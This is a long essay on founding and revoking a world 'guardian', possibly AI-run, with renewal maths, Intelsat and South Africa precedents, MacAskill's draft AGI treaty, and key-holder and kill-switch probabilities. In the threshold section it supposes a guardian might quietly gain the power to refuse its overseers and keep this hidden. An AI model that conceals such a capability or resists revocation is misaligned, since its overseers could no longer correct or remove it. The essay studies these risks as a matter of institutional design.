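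Suber also borrows Hart's distinction between two kinds of power, which affects whether a guardian can abdicate. A "continuing" power is unlimited except that it can't permanently limit itself, while a "self-embracing" power can permanently limit or end itself. Of the two, only self-embracing power would let a guardian abdicate, but the guardian could also use it to give up the ability to abdicate, which would make its power continuing. Suber points out that a continuing power can't then become self-embracing again. Founders who let the guardian rewrite its own charter so that it can leave may also be letting it make itself permanent.

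### Four defences that a tyrant could borrow

Supporters of a guardian can argue in several ways that creating it is consistent with its rule against irreversible acts. A fair way to test these arguments is to imagine them coming from someone who wants absolute power and has no interest in reflection.

The simplest defence is that the founders broke no rule, because the rule bound nobody until they had founded the guardian. A person who built a house before the first planning law didn't need a permit. But the reasons for the rule already applied before the founding. MacAskill wants people to wait because they are probably making serious moral mistakes, and founders can make such mistakes too. A tyrant who seized power before the guardian was ready could use the same defence. Once people knew that a founding was coming, everyone with an irreversible project would have a reason to finish it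 first. The defence also can't justify abolishing the guardian, because by then the rule is in force.

It also matters who would hear a complaint about the founding, because a guardian asked to judge its own founding would probably uphold it. The High Court of Chivalry, set up in the fourteenth century to deal with the misuse of coats of arms, had not sat for centuries when a case reached it in 1954. Futility Closet's *Bootstraps* (2016) recounts that the court first had to rule on whether it still existed, and decided that it did.

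The founders might instead write an exemption into the rule: no irreversible acts except the founding and ending of this guardian. That removes the logical difficulty, but people can exempt any act this way, and a tyrant would exempt his own seizure of power. Critics made the same complaint about Ross's unwritten rule, which authorised exactly what he needed. To show how arbitrary it was, da Silva offers variants in which the choice of a successor needs the approval of a group of experts, a representative of the Catholic Church or the richest person in the country. The founders therefore need a reason from outside the rule why their act deserves an exemption and the tyrant's doesn't.

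Exempting the guardian's abolition from the rule is more useful, since it stops the guardian from using the rule to veto its own abolition. But anyone who wants to carry out a forbidden act would then try to have the guardian abolished first. The exemption's safety therefore depends on its conditions for who may abolish the guardian and how.

The most natural reason for exempting the founding is that it prevents greater losses. That changes the rule from a prohibition into the goal of minimising irreversible losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a permanent disaster without a guardian. With one, the chance falls to 5%, but there is also a 10% chance that the guardian never leaves. If both outcomes are equally bad and never happen together, founding the guardian serves the goal, because it reduces the total risk from 20% to 15%. When deciding whether to leave,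 the guardian would then have to compare the losses from leaving with the losses from staying, and could no longer assume that staying causes no loss.

This is the best of the replies, but also the one a tyrant could most easily use to justify his rule. He can claim that the chance of disaster without him is 50%, and admit to a 5% chance of disaster under his rule and a 40% chance of never giving up power. His rule would still serve the goal better, because those two risks add up to only 45%. Nobody can check the figures in advance. The selection effect that Ord described also applies to founders, because the people most eager to found a guardian will tend to be those who overestimate the danger of not having one or underestimate the danger of their own rule. A guardian with a goal may also stop being an authority that can only veto acts, because it could often reduce irreversible losses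 further by censoring research or disarming people who have done nothing yet.

The last defence is that doing nothing also closes off options. MacAskill argues that if people leave the competition between cultures entirely alone, the ideologies that produce the most military power will try to suppress the rest. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as saying that "if lock-in is going to occur either way", people should push for values that are open-minded and morally exploratory. On this view, delay isn't a safe option for the founders. If both courses close off the future, a strict prohibition gives no guidance, and people have to compare the losses.

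If Hanson is right that strong central powers could cause lock-in, a guardian might only hasten it. MacAskill also fears that whoever first grabs the resources of space will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners often lose their lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. The comparison is more reassuring about ordinary wealth than about a settler who can defend a whole star system and answers to no court or regulator.

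Even if delay has drawbacks, it usually leaves more options open than founding a guardian, which can normally wait a year but may not be reversible once done. The argument from inaction is therefore strongest when the chance to found a guardian is about to disappear. A tyrant will always claim that it is, warning that someone worse will take power if he doesn't, and he may sincerely believe it. Stocker remarks that it may have been rational for the Allies to develop nuclear weapons, despite the danger to humanity, to keep the Axis powers from having them first, but every side in a race can reason this way at the same time.

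### What to ask of a design

None of these defences can tell a guardian from a tyrant by its wording alone. The difference has to come from how the founders build the institution and what other people can still do about it. Three questions help in judging a design:

- Where does the irreversible step now lie?
- Who takes it?
- Is it smaller, later or better informed than before?

The questions matter because a design can appear to remove the irreversible step when it has only moved it to another time, person or rule. Ross's solution is a clear case of this relocation. It made Article 88 changeable, but only under a higher rule that could not be changed. Nobody in particular had chosen that rule, and it was no smaller, came no later and rested on no better information than the one it replaced. A charter that let the guardian change everything except one master clause would have the same fault.

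Relocation can still be an improvement. A step is smaller if it would close off less were it a mistake, or if people would have a better chance of undoing it. Creating a guardian with power only over launches out of the solar system would be a smaller step than creating one that also controlled every large computer, provided the narrower guardian could still do its job.

Deciding later is usually better too, since people will have had more time to think, but they may still think badly. Stocker suspects that the philosophers of a long reflection might defend the society that supports them as blindly as Aristotle defended slavery. An assembly that decides the guardian's future after two hundred years will know far more than the founders did, but all its members will have grown up under the guardian. Their decision will be better informed only if they have heard the case against the guardian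 and have some idea of what life would be like without it.

Anyone who claims that founding the guardian is reversible should be able to name the last day on which someone could undo it, and say who that would be.

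## Founding the guardian in stages

Staged founding replaces one large grant of power with a series of small ones. A guardian might begin with a one-month mandate over a single kind of act, such as launches out of the solar system, while states keep their own armies and pay its staff. Its power lapses at the end of the month unless they renew it. If all goes well, they might renew it for a year and add inspections of large computing centres, and some years later they might let it have its own forces. Before reflection begins, people would have to defend only the next stage rather than a permanent authority.

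### Pauses that extend themselves

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that a period of reflection of any length could begin with one month. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on track to reach a near-best outcome, whatever that may be.) In his first example, AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, and the leading country pauses frontier AI development for a month. Its leaders may then see that they need more time and add another month, then a few more. MacAskill thinks a leading country could plausibly do this alone and keep its lead, whereas a ban lasting decades would be much harder to achieve. The leaders would also know more when they decided how long to wait, and they would have advice from better AI systems than today's.

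In his second example, the leading country invites every other country to a constitutional convention when AI is as capable as people and reliably does what they intend. The delegates have one month to settle questions such as who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. The process might take a few months, or thousands of years if people want to do all the thinking themselves.

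The same essay describes how a tyranny could grow this way. The leaders of a world government begin with only ten years of secure power, use them to make it very likely that they will stay for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders don't need a grand plan at the start, and the point of no return may come well before anyone has the means to rule forever. He thinks leaders could probably start on such a path already.

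MacAskill presents bootstrapping as "a positive version of the same dynamic", and in both cases somebody does use each term to make the next one more likely. The tyrants gather the means to stay in power, while the deliberators find reasons to continue. No one could tell the two apart from the dates of the renewals alone.

In a reply to MacAskill, Jacob Watts pointed out that a government that entrenches itself wants the same thing throughout, and its power helps it get more power. People's motives can change during a pause, so it is less clear why the terms should get longer. The terms will lengthen if a little reflection shows people that they need more, but people could also get bored or lose their nerve, and the pause would be over in six weeks. Watts added that a series of ever longer constitutions is itself a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on.

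Another reader, OscarD, worried that people who want fast progress may see a slippery slope towards an indefinite pause, and that telling them a short pause might turn into a long one makes it harder to win their support for the short one. OscarD did not conclude that supporters should hide the idea. But the worry weakens the plan's main advantage, because people accept a one-month pause most easily when they expect it to end after a month.

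With a staged guardian, both causes would operate at once. Governments might honestly come to think that it should continue, but meanwhile the guardian would be recruiting inspectors, improving its weapons and learning where everyone else keeps theirs. Unless governments could still have ended it, its long run of renewals would not show that they approved of it.

### The arithmetic of renewal

Ord's figures for existential security, and the earlier example of a guardian that people grow fond of, are both cases of a general result about repeated risks. Let xₙ be the chance that the guardian exits at its nth renewal, given that it has lasted until then. The chance that it is still there after N renewals is

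(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) … (1 − x_N).

The chance that it never exits is the limit of this product as N goes to infinity. If every xₙ is below 1, that limit is above zero exactly when the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … is finite.

The proof uses the fact that 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ for any x between 0 and 1, so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the xₙ. If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero and the guardian is certain to exit eventually. If the sum is finite, the exit chances from some renewal onward add up to less than a half. A guardian that reaches that renewal has a better than even chance of never exiting, and it has some chance of reaching it because none of the earlier exits was certain.

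| Chance of exit at successive renewals | Still there after 5 renewals | Still there after 50 | Never exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 … | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% … | 30% | 29% | 29% |

The chance of exit has to fall quickly to make a guardian permanent, as it does in the third row but not the second. The third-row guardian is much more likely than the first-row one to have gone after five renewals, so it looks safer for quite a while. But if it is still there by then, it has about a 97% chance of staying for ever. Founders who judged the design by its first few renewals would be falsely reassured.

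"Eventually" can also mean a very long time if the terms get longer. Suppose each renewal carries a 10% chance of exit and the terms double, as in MacAskill's example of ten years, then twenty, then forty. The guardian would face only nine renewals in its first ten thousand years, so it would have a 39% chance of lasting that long and about a 19% chance of lasting a million years. With terms fixed at ten years, it would have practically no chance of reaching ten thousand. Founders who want renewals to protect them therefore have to limit the length of the terms as well.

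But a high chance of exit can end the guardian too soon. With monthly renewals and a 10% chance of exit at each, the guardian has only a 28% chance of surviving its first year, and the reflection would probably end before it had achieved anything. Founders want a chance of exit that stays near zero while the reflection still needs protection and rises steeply once it doesn't. That depends on who decides at each renewal and what they want. In two real cases, people kept a promise to renegotiate, and in both, those who could have refused had good reasons to agree.

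### Why the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in the technology in the early 1960s and could have built the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US chose a joint project because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. To save time, the US negotiated with a small group of allies and left the permanent terms until later.

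The interim terms took effect on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Foreign Office's edition of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). They gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. COMSAT, an American company, managed the satellites.

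In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. The interim agreement required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, a deadline repeated in an American position paper of October 1967 in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. Negotiations opened in February 1969 and took 27 months. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation in the later rounds, recalls that his predecessor's predecessor had expected to finish in a single meeting.

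The permanent terms came into force on 12 February 1973. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, which the United Nations published in 1981, no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members shared any excess equally. A 40% share could still block a decision that needed two thirds of the votes. But the board could also pass a decision if all but three of its members agreed, regardless of voting shares, so the United States could lose even with two allies. The United States also had to accept regional satellite systems outside Intelsat, which it had wanted to rule out. Intelsat could find that such a system would harm it, but Washburn says these findings were only recommendations and carried no sanctions.

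The promise alone probably doesn't explain why the United States gave up so much. Everyone had expected its technological lead to shrink, and the Europeans had insisted on later talks because they would be in a stronger position by then. The American negotiators knew this and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. According to Washburn, COMSAT also recognised that other countries' use of the satellites was growing faster than America's, so the American share would have fallen anyway. Membership rose from 69 countries to 79 during the talks.

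The Americans also needed other countries' cooperation, because foreign governments had to build ground stations or let others do so, and each country had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. A system that its members resented would have been poor propaganda. By 1973 the United States already had what it most wanted from its early control, a system of geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the Earth and could serve poor countries with cheap ground stations. Forethought describes the bargain as the United States trading long-term influence for speed and short-term influence.

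The United States still had one source of strong leverage, because its allies depended on American rockets. In a declassified memo held by the National Archives, an official worries that if Washington launched a Canadian satellite system wholly independent of Intelsat, it could not deny the Europeans the same help. Washington eventually gave up part of this advantage too. A document published by the U.S. State Department describes an assurance that the United States would launch European satellites if Intelsat had made no finding against them, even if the United States had voted for such a finding.

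A guardian would face some of these pressures in its first stages, when it still needs governments to admit its inspectors and fund it. Later, most of them would weaken or reverse. America's relative strength was falling, but a guardian's would rise as it armed, and would have to rise for it to do its job. Intelsat also had to compete with domestic and regional satellites and then with fibre-optic cables, and its owners privatised it in 2001. A guardian can't allow that kind of competition, because a rival that approved launches on easier terms would make it pointless. By 1973, the United States had also achieved its main aim and had little to lose by sharing control. A guardian wouldn't be in that position until the reflection is over.

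Intelsat is also better evidence about sharing control of an institution than about ending one. The members changed who ran it, and it continued for another 28 years. It is only one case, and Forethought chose it as a model partly because it succeeded. Other provisional arrangements have stayed in place. The founders of West Germany called their 1949 constitution a Basic Law because they meant it to last only until reunification, and Germany is still governed under it. Most Germans seem content with that, but it shows that calling an arrangement provisional doesn't ensure that anyone will replace it.

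### South Africa's two constitutions

South Africans also made a constitution in two stages, and they planned more carefully for the possibility that the second stage would fail. In the early 1990s the National Party government controlled the state and the army, but most of the population supported the African National Congress (ANC). Neither could impose a settlement on the other. The government wanted guarantees before it gave up power, and the ANC insisted that only an elected assembly had the right to write the constitution.

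The compromise was an interim constitution, which parliament passed in 1993 and which took effect with the first democratic election in April 1994. It gave the new parliament two years to pass a successor by a two-thirds majority. The successor had to comply with 34 principles that the negotiators had agreed in advance, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that it did. If the parties couldn't reach a two-thirds majority, the interim constitution provided for a panel of experts, then a referendum, and as a last resort a new election, so nobody could keep the interim terms in place just by refusing to agree.

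The ANC won slightly less than two thirds of the seats, so it needed votes from other parties. Parliament, sitting as a constitutional assembly, adopted a text in May 1996. In September the court refused to certify it, partly because it gave the provinces substantially weaker powers than the interim constitution had. The assembly amended the text, the court certified the new version in December, and it took effect in February 1997.

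The design did relocate part of the decision to an earlier date and, as with Ross's unwritten rule, to something that nobody could change. The unelected negotiators of 1993 settled some of the most important questions in the 34 unamendable principles before the elected assembly met. But the principles controlled the writing of only one document. They no longer applied once the court had certified it, and parliament has amended the constitution many times since. The fixed part was small and lasted about three years, so this is a good example of a relocated step that is also smaller.

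Founders of a guardian could copy much of this. They could fix a few principles for the first stage, set a deadline for the second, have an independent court check the result and say what happens if nobody agrees. The court would be the hardest part to copy. The original court had no soldiers to enforce its refusal in September 1996, which counted because the large parties wanted the settlement to succeed and none of them could easily govern the country against the others. A guardian might need other people's cooperation just as much in its first year, but once it no longer did, the court's decision would constrain it much less.

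### An interim treaty for AGI

MacAskill has drafted a treaty that would apply the Intelsat model to AI, as an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes that note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. He only tentatively favours such a project and says he is sure many of the specifics are wrong.

Nine founding members would build AGI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work out to one or more companies. Other countries, including China, could join. No member could train an AI model above a certain size without the project's approval. Non-members that kept to the same limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the technology, while countries that broke it would lose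 all AI-related trade. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them, with votes in proportion. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as which values the AI should have or when to release it, would need two thirds.

The project's purpose is to build something, so it is not a reflection guardian. But it would have a monopoly on the most powerful AI, which MacAskill wants partly so that it can slow down or pause for a few months at a time. A guardian would need much the same control over everyone else's AI. He also wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, so the treaty is interim. The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

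By that date there may be little left to negotiate. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that AI algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and that the economy could start to double every year, making it 32 times larger after five years. The United States can't easily act alone now, because it depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch machines for making advanced chips. Forethought notes that this could change if the United States built up its own chip industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. Countries that are essential partners when they sign the treaty might have nothing the project needs by the time they renegotiate. Elsewhere in the note, MacAskill proposes technical safeguards for them, such as switches to shut down data centres and divided keys to the AI models. The draft treaty omits these safeguards, and they would protect the other members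 only while the technology worked.

The draft also has no rule for what happens if the members fail to agree. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, which needs a two-thirds majority, and the other members can't reach that without the United States because they hold at most 48% of the shares. If definitive arrangements need the same majority, the United States could keep the interim terms by voting against every alternative. It had a veto in Intelsat's interim period too, but everyone then expected its position to weaken, whereas here it might expect delay to strengthen its position. Forethought similarly warns that the United States may be less willing to repeat the Intelsat bargain if its dominance increases over time.

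The clause is still better than permanent terms written before anyone has seen AGI, because people would know far more five years after building it than they do now. But during those five years, most people may lose their say in the decision. The members could renegotiate earlier, for instance when AI systems reached some level of ability short of AGI. They would know less then, but they could still refuse to sign. MacAskill's wording allows this, because five years is only a maximum, though it gives the strongest member no reason to renegotiate early.

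### The threshold

In the early stages, governments decide whether the guardian continues. Once it is strong enough to do the job described at the start, it can stop any coalition, including one trying to let its mandate lapse. So at some stage the guardian must become able to block a decision not to renew it. If the founders stop before that stage, they have a useful but weaker body that a large enough coalition could defeat. Going past it is the irreversible step, which the earlier stages only postponed.

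Suppose governments have a 10% chance of ending the guardian at each renewal until it passes this threshold, and no chance afterwards. If the threshold comes after five renewals, the guardian has a 59% chance of reaching it. If it comes after twenty, the chance is 12%. The later threshold looks much safer only because governments usually abolish the guardian before it can protect anything. If the reflection does need a full guardian, the founders want it to reach the threshold, and they then have to rely on its willingness to leave, just as if they had founded it all at once.

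Governments may also fail to notice when the guardian becomes strong enough to refuse them. The renewal that takes it past that point might add only two hundred inspectors and a few ships, as the previous one did. The guardian could also pass that point between renewals without growing, because governments that feel safe under its protection might cut their own armies, and the officers who knew how to fight without it would retire. The guardian would probably be the first to realise that it could refuse. Even a conscientious guardian would have little reason to announce this, since the news might provoke an attack or encourage someone to launch a probe while there was still time.

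If the founders do know roughly where the threshold lies, they can treat the last renewal before it as the true founding, hold the full debate then and require a much larger majority. The advantage over a single founding is that they would decide later, after years of reflection and some experience of how the guardian behaves. That experience is less informative than it seems, because officials who could lose their mandate next month have an obvious reason to behave well. The step would also be no smaller than in a single founding, since the guardian would end up with the same power.

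Governments could look for the threshold by holding a rehearsal before each renewal, with the guardian standing down for a day while they check that they could keep it from returning. If the guardian stood down when asked, the rehearsal would show only that it was willing to. To find out whether they could force it to, governments would have to try while it resisted. That would risk a war, and most of them would prefer to put the question off until the next renewal.

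## Giving someone the power to revoke the guardian

Governments that renew a guardian's mandate may not notice when the guardian becomes able to refuse them. Founders could instead use the charter to give a revoker the right to end the guardian at any time. The revoker might be a court, an assembly of governments, a referendum of everyone alive or a few people with cryptographic keys. In each case the founders have to decide how strong to make the revoker.

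### The revoker dilemma

Suppose the revoker gives the order and the guardian refuses to go. Either the revoker can force it out or it can't.

If the revoker can remove the guardian without its consent, the guardian can't protect anyone from the revoker, which could remove the guardian and then launch any probe it liked. The revoker then holds the final power, and people need somebody to guard the revoker. If the revoker needs the guardian's consent, revocation is only a request that the guardian can refuse.

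Founders might try to get round this by giving the revoker only a switch that disables the guardian's weapons, with no army or rockets of its own. This would be an improvement, because the revoker could end the guardian without being able to rule in its place. But the revoker could also threaten to use the switch unless the guardian let one particular probe leave, and the guardian might agree in order to keep its power to stop the rest. The revoker could use the same threat to influence anything else the guardian does.

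Thomas Hobbes described the same problem in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution*). He thinks one of the opinions that destroy states is that a sovereign, the person or assembly with the highest authority, is subject to the laws. If the laws are above the sovereign, Hobbes argues, somebody must be able to judge and punish him. That would make the judge a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him, and so on without end.

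Hobbes argued that whoever has the power to punish a sovereign is the sovereign. People often loosen this to the claim that whoever can limit a sovereign is the sovereign, which is harder to defend because a mountain range can limit a king without ruling his country.

Hobbes concluded that the highest power should be undivided and unlimited, which would mean that no one could revoke the guardian. But his own examples show that limits on rulers can work. He complains that kings who give up some power can't easily take it back, because foreigners support the people who hold the kings to their promises. The Pope supported Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French supported the barons against King John. If a guardian had authority over the whole world, there would be no outside power to support the people trying to limit it.

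*Leviathan* also leaves out the possibility that different people have final authority over different questions. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a complex system like that of the United States may escape the regress if definite rules settle who decides what. It adds that the power to enforce decisions must lie with whoever has the power to make them. A charter that lets an assembly decide when to remove the guardian, but leaves all the weapons with the guardian, fails that condition.

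Hobbes observes in the chapter *Of Civil Laws* (Standard Ebooks) that a ruler who can repeal laws can free himself from them whenever he likes. Similarly, if the guardian can amend the clause on revocation, it can remove the clause as soon as somebody tries to use it. North and Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of seventeenth-century England, also argue that rules have very different effects when a ruler can readily revise them than when he can't. But making the clause unamendable isn't enough, because the guardian could still ignore it.

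Perhaps the guardian would accept the limit for its own reasons. Arvan says in *Why Hobbes Cannot Limit the Leviathan* that a follower of Hobbes would have to show that restraint serves the ruler's own ends, and that neither Hobbes nor his modern defender Larry May has shown this. Founders have one advantage over Hobbes, since they can try to choose the guardian's ends.

### Guards who watch one another

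In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) thought Hobbes's kind of regress was avoidable. He separates the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which also includes everything people could do by breaking the rules. If a charter requires a guardian to disarm when it receives a valid revocation, the guardian in the true game can still keep its weapons and arrest whoever delivers it. Enforcement succeeds only if breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, so the founders have to know what would happen to a guardian that ignored its revocation.

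Hurwicz's best-known answer uses three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Every guard is watched without adding a fourth, so a finite number of guards can be enough if being watched makes each one behave honestly, but the founders still have to ensure that it does.

Military strength alone can't make a circle of guards work. If guard 2 could defeat guard 1, guard 3 could defeat guard 2 and guard 1 could defeat guard 3, then on any single scale of strength guard 1 would be stronger than itself. The guards need different kinds of power. For example, a court may depend on an assembly for its budget, the assembly on voters for its seats, and the voters on the court for fair elections. To bring the guardian into such a circle, somebody has to control something it can't do without, such as fuel or spare parts.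 But whoever controls that supply can bring the guardian down, which makes them a revoker strong enough to overpower it.

The circle might still be useful if the dependence works slowly. A guardian with twenty years of supplies could defeat any sudden attack, but it couldn't survive a boycott by its suppliers that lasted a generation. A group that wanted to launch a probe would have to keep up the boycott for twenty years while everyone else asked why. People with a lasting objection to the guardian could manage that more easily than people with a secret plan. However, the design fails if the guardian can use those twenty years to find other suppliers or build its own factories, which AI might make easy.

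Whoever can revoke the guardian might also collude with it. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. He uses the case to show that self-interest can stop corruption without an endless series of guards. But the officials' incentive to expose the scheme would disappear if the guardian controlled every senior post worth having.

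Hurwicz has other ways to end the regress, and they too have conditions:

- Voters can act as the top-level guardians, provided that they vote freely and that the officials they reject leave.
- Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to restrain others. He thinks they may be rare but do exist. A guardian run by them would go when asked, but the founders can't choose who will run it in three thousand years.
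- Some rules need no human guards. He mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. These work on drivers in a hurry, whereas a guardian would have engineers and plenty of time.

### Citizens who agree on a limit

Many weak people can sometimes control a strong ruler by acting together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits when doing so is in their interest, which it can be if they expect citizens to react together to a violation. This avoids a regress of enforcers because nobody above the ruler has to enforce the limits.

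An example with invented numbers shows why agreement on the line matters. Ten regions live under a guardian, and at least seven must resist together to remove it. Compared with staying out, a region gains 4 units by joining a successful revolt and loses 6 by joining a failed one. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth it when 4p is greater than 6(1 − p), which means p is above 60%. All ten regions may want the guardian gone and still do nothing, because each doubts that six others will join.

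Suppose the charter requires the guardian to leave within a year of losing two successive votes in a world assembly. Everyone can see if it breaks this rule, and knows that everyone else can see it too. Their estimates of p can then rise above 60% at the same time. If the officials expect this, they will leave on time and there will be no uprising. A rule that the guardian must leave "when reflection is complete" would be far less useful, because people would disagree about whether that day had come.

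*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* surveys this line of research. Its conditions for a constitution that enforces itself include clear public limits and an exchange that benefits both ruler and citizens. A weak guardian gets money and recruits from such an exchange, but one that could take both by force has less reason to keep its side of the deal.

Weingast adds that differences between citizens make it hard for them to coordinate without central direction. In the example, a guardian could give four regions cheap energy and a promise of good planets later. Only six regions would then have a reason to resist, one fewer than the seven needed.

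Citizens who coordinate perfectly must still be able to win. A guardian strong enough for its task can stop any coalition, even all ten regions at once, so p is zero however clear the rule is. Weingast's mechanism can restrain a guardian that is still gaining strength, but it stops working once the guardian reaches full strength, which is when revocation matters most. It can also fail earlier if the guardian keeps people from learning what others intend, though censorship on that scale would ruin the reflection too.

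Ertürk (2019) argues in *Elite Collective Agency and the State* that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among themselves. Founders are in a similar position with a guardian, which they want to be able to defy together but not alone. But a coalition large enough to defy the guardian could also launch a probe.

The problem is also unsolved for ordinary states. Bandeira (2024) writes in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* that it remains unclear when powerful leaders would accept constitutional limits, particularly limits that other self-interested people must enforce.

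Coordination among the guardian's own staff is more promising. A ruler needs people to carry out orders, and Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundations of the Rule of Law* that human rights laws can affect what those people expect of one another. An administrator who thinks her colleagues will obey an illegal order has little to gain by refusing alone. If everyone knows what the law forbids, and knows that everyone else knows it, she may expect them to refuse too. A guardian strong enough to defeat every outside coalition could still be helpless if its inspectors and soldiers refused its orders.

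This is the best reply to the dilemma for a guardian with human staff, because the people who can stop it need not be able to conquer anyone else. They could still abuse their position. Someone who wants to launch a probe could bribe the staff at the launch site, and soldiers who can refuse to serve may also be able to stage a coup. The founders could reduce both dangers by drawing recruits from many countries and rotating them often.

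An AI guardian might have no such staff. Its systems could be trained to refuse illegal orders, but if they were copies of one model, they would probably all refuse or all obey when given the same evidence. Human officers can each make a partly separate judgement about whether an order is legal.

### Nine key-holders

If the founders find a way to make the guardian stop whenever enough key-holders order it to, anyone who captures this revocation procedure can defeat the guardian, however many ships and inspectors it has. For example, if three judges can dissolve the guardian, a group that wants to launch a probe needs to control only three judges.

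Founders could therefore require more keys, but this makes it harder to remove a guardian that should go. Suppose there are nine holders. Each has a 10% chance of having been bribed, threatened or deceived into turning their key when revocation would be wrong, and a 70% chance of being able and willing to turn it when revocation is right. The others may be ill, afraid or too fond of the guardian.

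If the holders are independent, the chance that exactly j of them are suborned is C(9, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁻ʲ, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from nine. The chance of a wrongful revocation is the sum of these terms from the required number of keys to nine. The chance that a rightful revocation fails uses the same formula, with j counting free holders, 0.7 replacing 0.1 and 0.3 replacing 0.9, summed over every j below the required number of keys.

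| Keys needed | Wrongful revocation | Rightful revocation fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 27% |

Going from three keys to six makes wrongful revocation about 800 times less likely and failure to revoke about 60 times more likely. Which is better depends partly on how often people attempt wrongful revocation. Suppose there is one serious, independent attempt every century. Over ten thousand years, a guardian that three keys can revoke is almost certain to be wrongly revoked, while one that needs six has about a 0.6% chance.

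If a rightful revocation fails, the key holders can try again. If their circumstances change completely between attempts, the chance of failing twice with six keys is about 7%, and of failing three times about 2%. A wrongful revocation needs to succeed only once, because nobody can recall the probe afterwards. This difference is a good argument for requiring many keys.

However, this depends heavily on the holders being independent. They may use the same security software, attend the same conferences or fear the same army. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one common cause determines the state of all nine holders at once, and that otherwise they are independent. Each still has a 10% chance of having been suborned and a 70% chance of being free to act, but the correlation between any two holders is now 0.1.

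| Keys needed | Wrongful revocation, correlation 0.1 | Rightful revocation fails, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 27% |

A correlation this small makes wrongful revocation more than 150 times as likely when six keys are required. Requiring more keys can't reduce the risk below 1%, the chance that a single event suborns every holder. Over a hundred centuries, the chance that the guardian is wrongly revoked rises from 0.6% to about 64%. Requiring a sixth key now adds almost no protection against wrongful revocation and more than doubles the chance of failure. If the correlation were perfect, nine holders would be no better than one, and the chances of wrongful revocation and failure would be 10% and 30%, however many keys were required.

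Correlation also makes repeated attempts less useful. If the guardian has frightened four of the nine holders into silence, a revocation that needs six keys will fail this year and next year for the same reason. Founders should therefore put more effort into making the holders different than into adding more of them. They could choose holders by different methods, in countries with different allies, and give them keys that rely on different technologies.

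Making revocation less useful to people who want a blocked act would also help. The German parliament can dismiss a chancellor by a vote of no confidence only if it elects a successor at the same time. Key-holders could likewise be allowed to replace the guardian but not to leave the post empty. A group that wanted to launch a probe would then have to install a guardian willing to allow it, and other people might notice. Ending guardianship would be a separate decision from removing a bad guardian, and could require a much larger majority. But there would then always be some guardian until that majority agreed.

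### Switches and keys for nine governments

MacAskill's 2026 plan for an international AGI project also has nine holders, the founding governments. Its safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Forethought's note describes two devices that work in opposite directions.

The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. MacAskill leaves open whether one leader could shut down everything alone. If one could, and each had a 10% chance of shutting it down wrongly and a 70% chance of shutting it down when warranted, as in the example above, there would be a 61% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown and a 0.002% chance that nobody made a warranted one. The risk of a wrongful shutdown could be tolerable for a research project, which can restart the next morning, but a reflection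 guardian that is shut down for a night may fail to block a launch.

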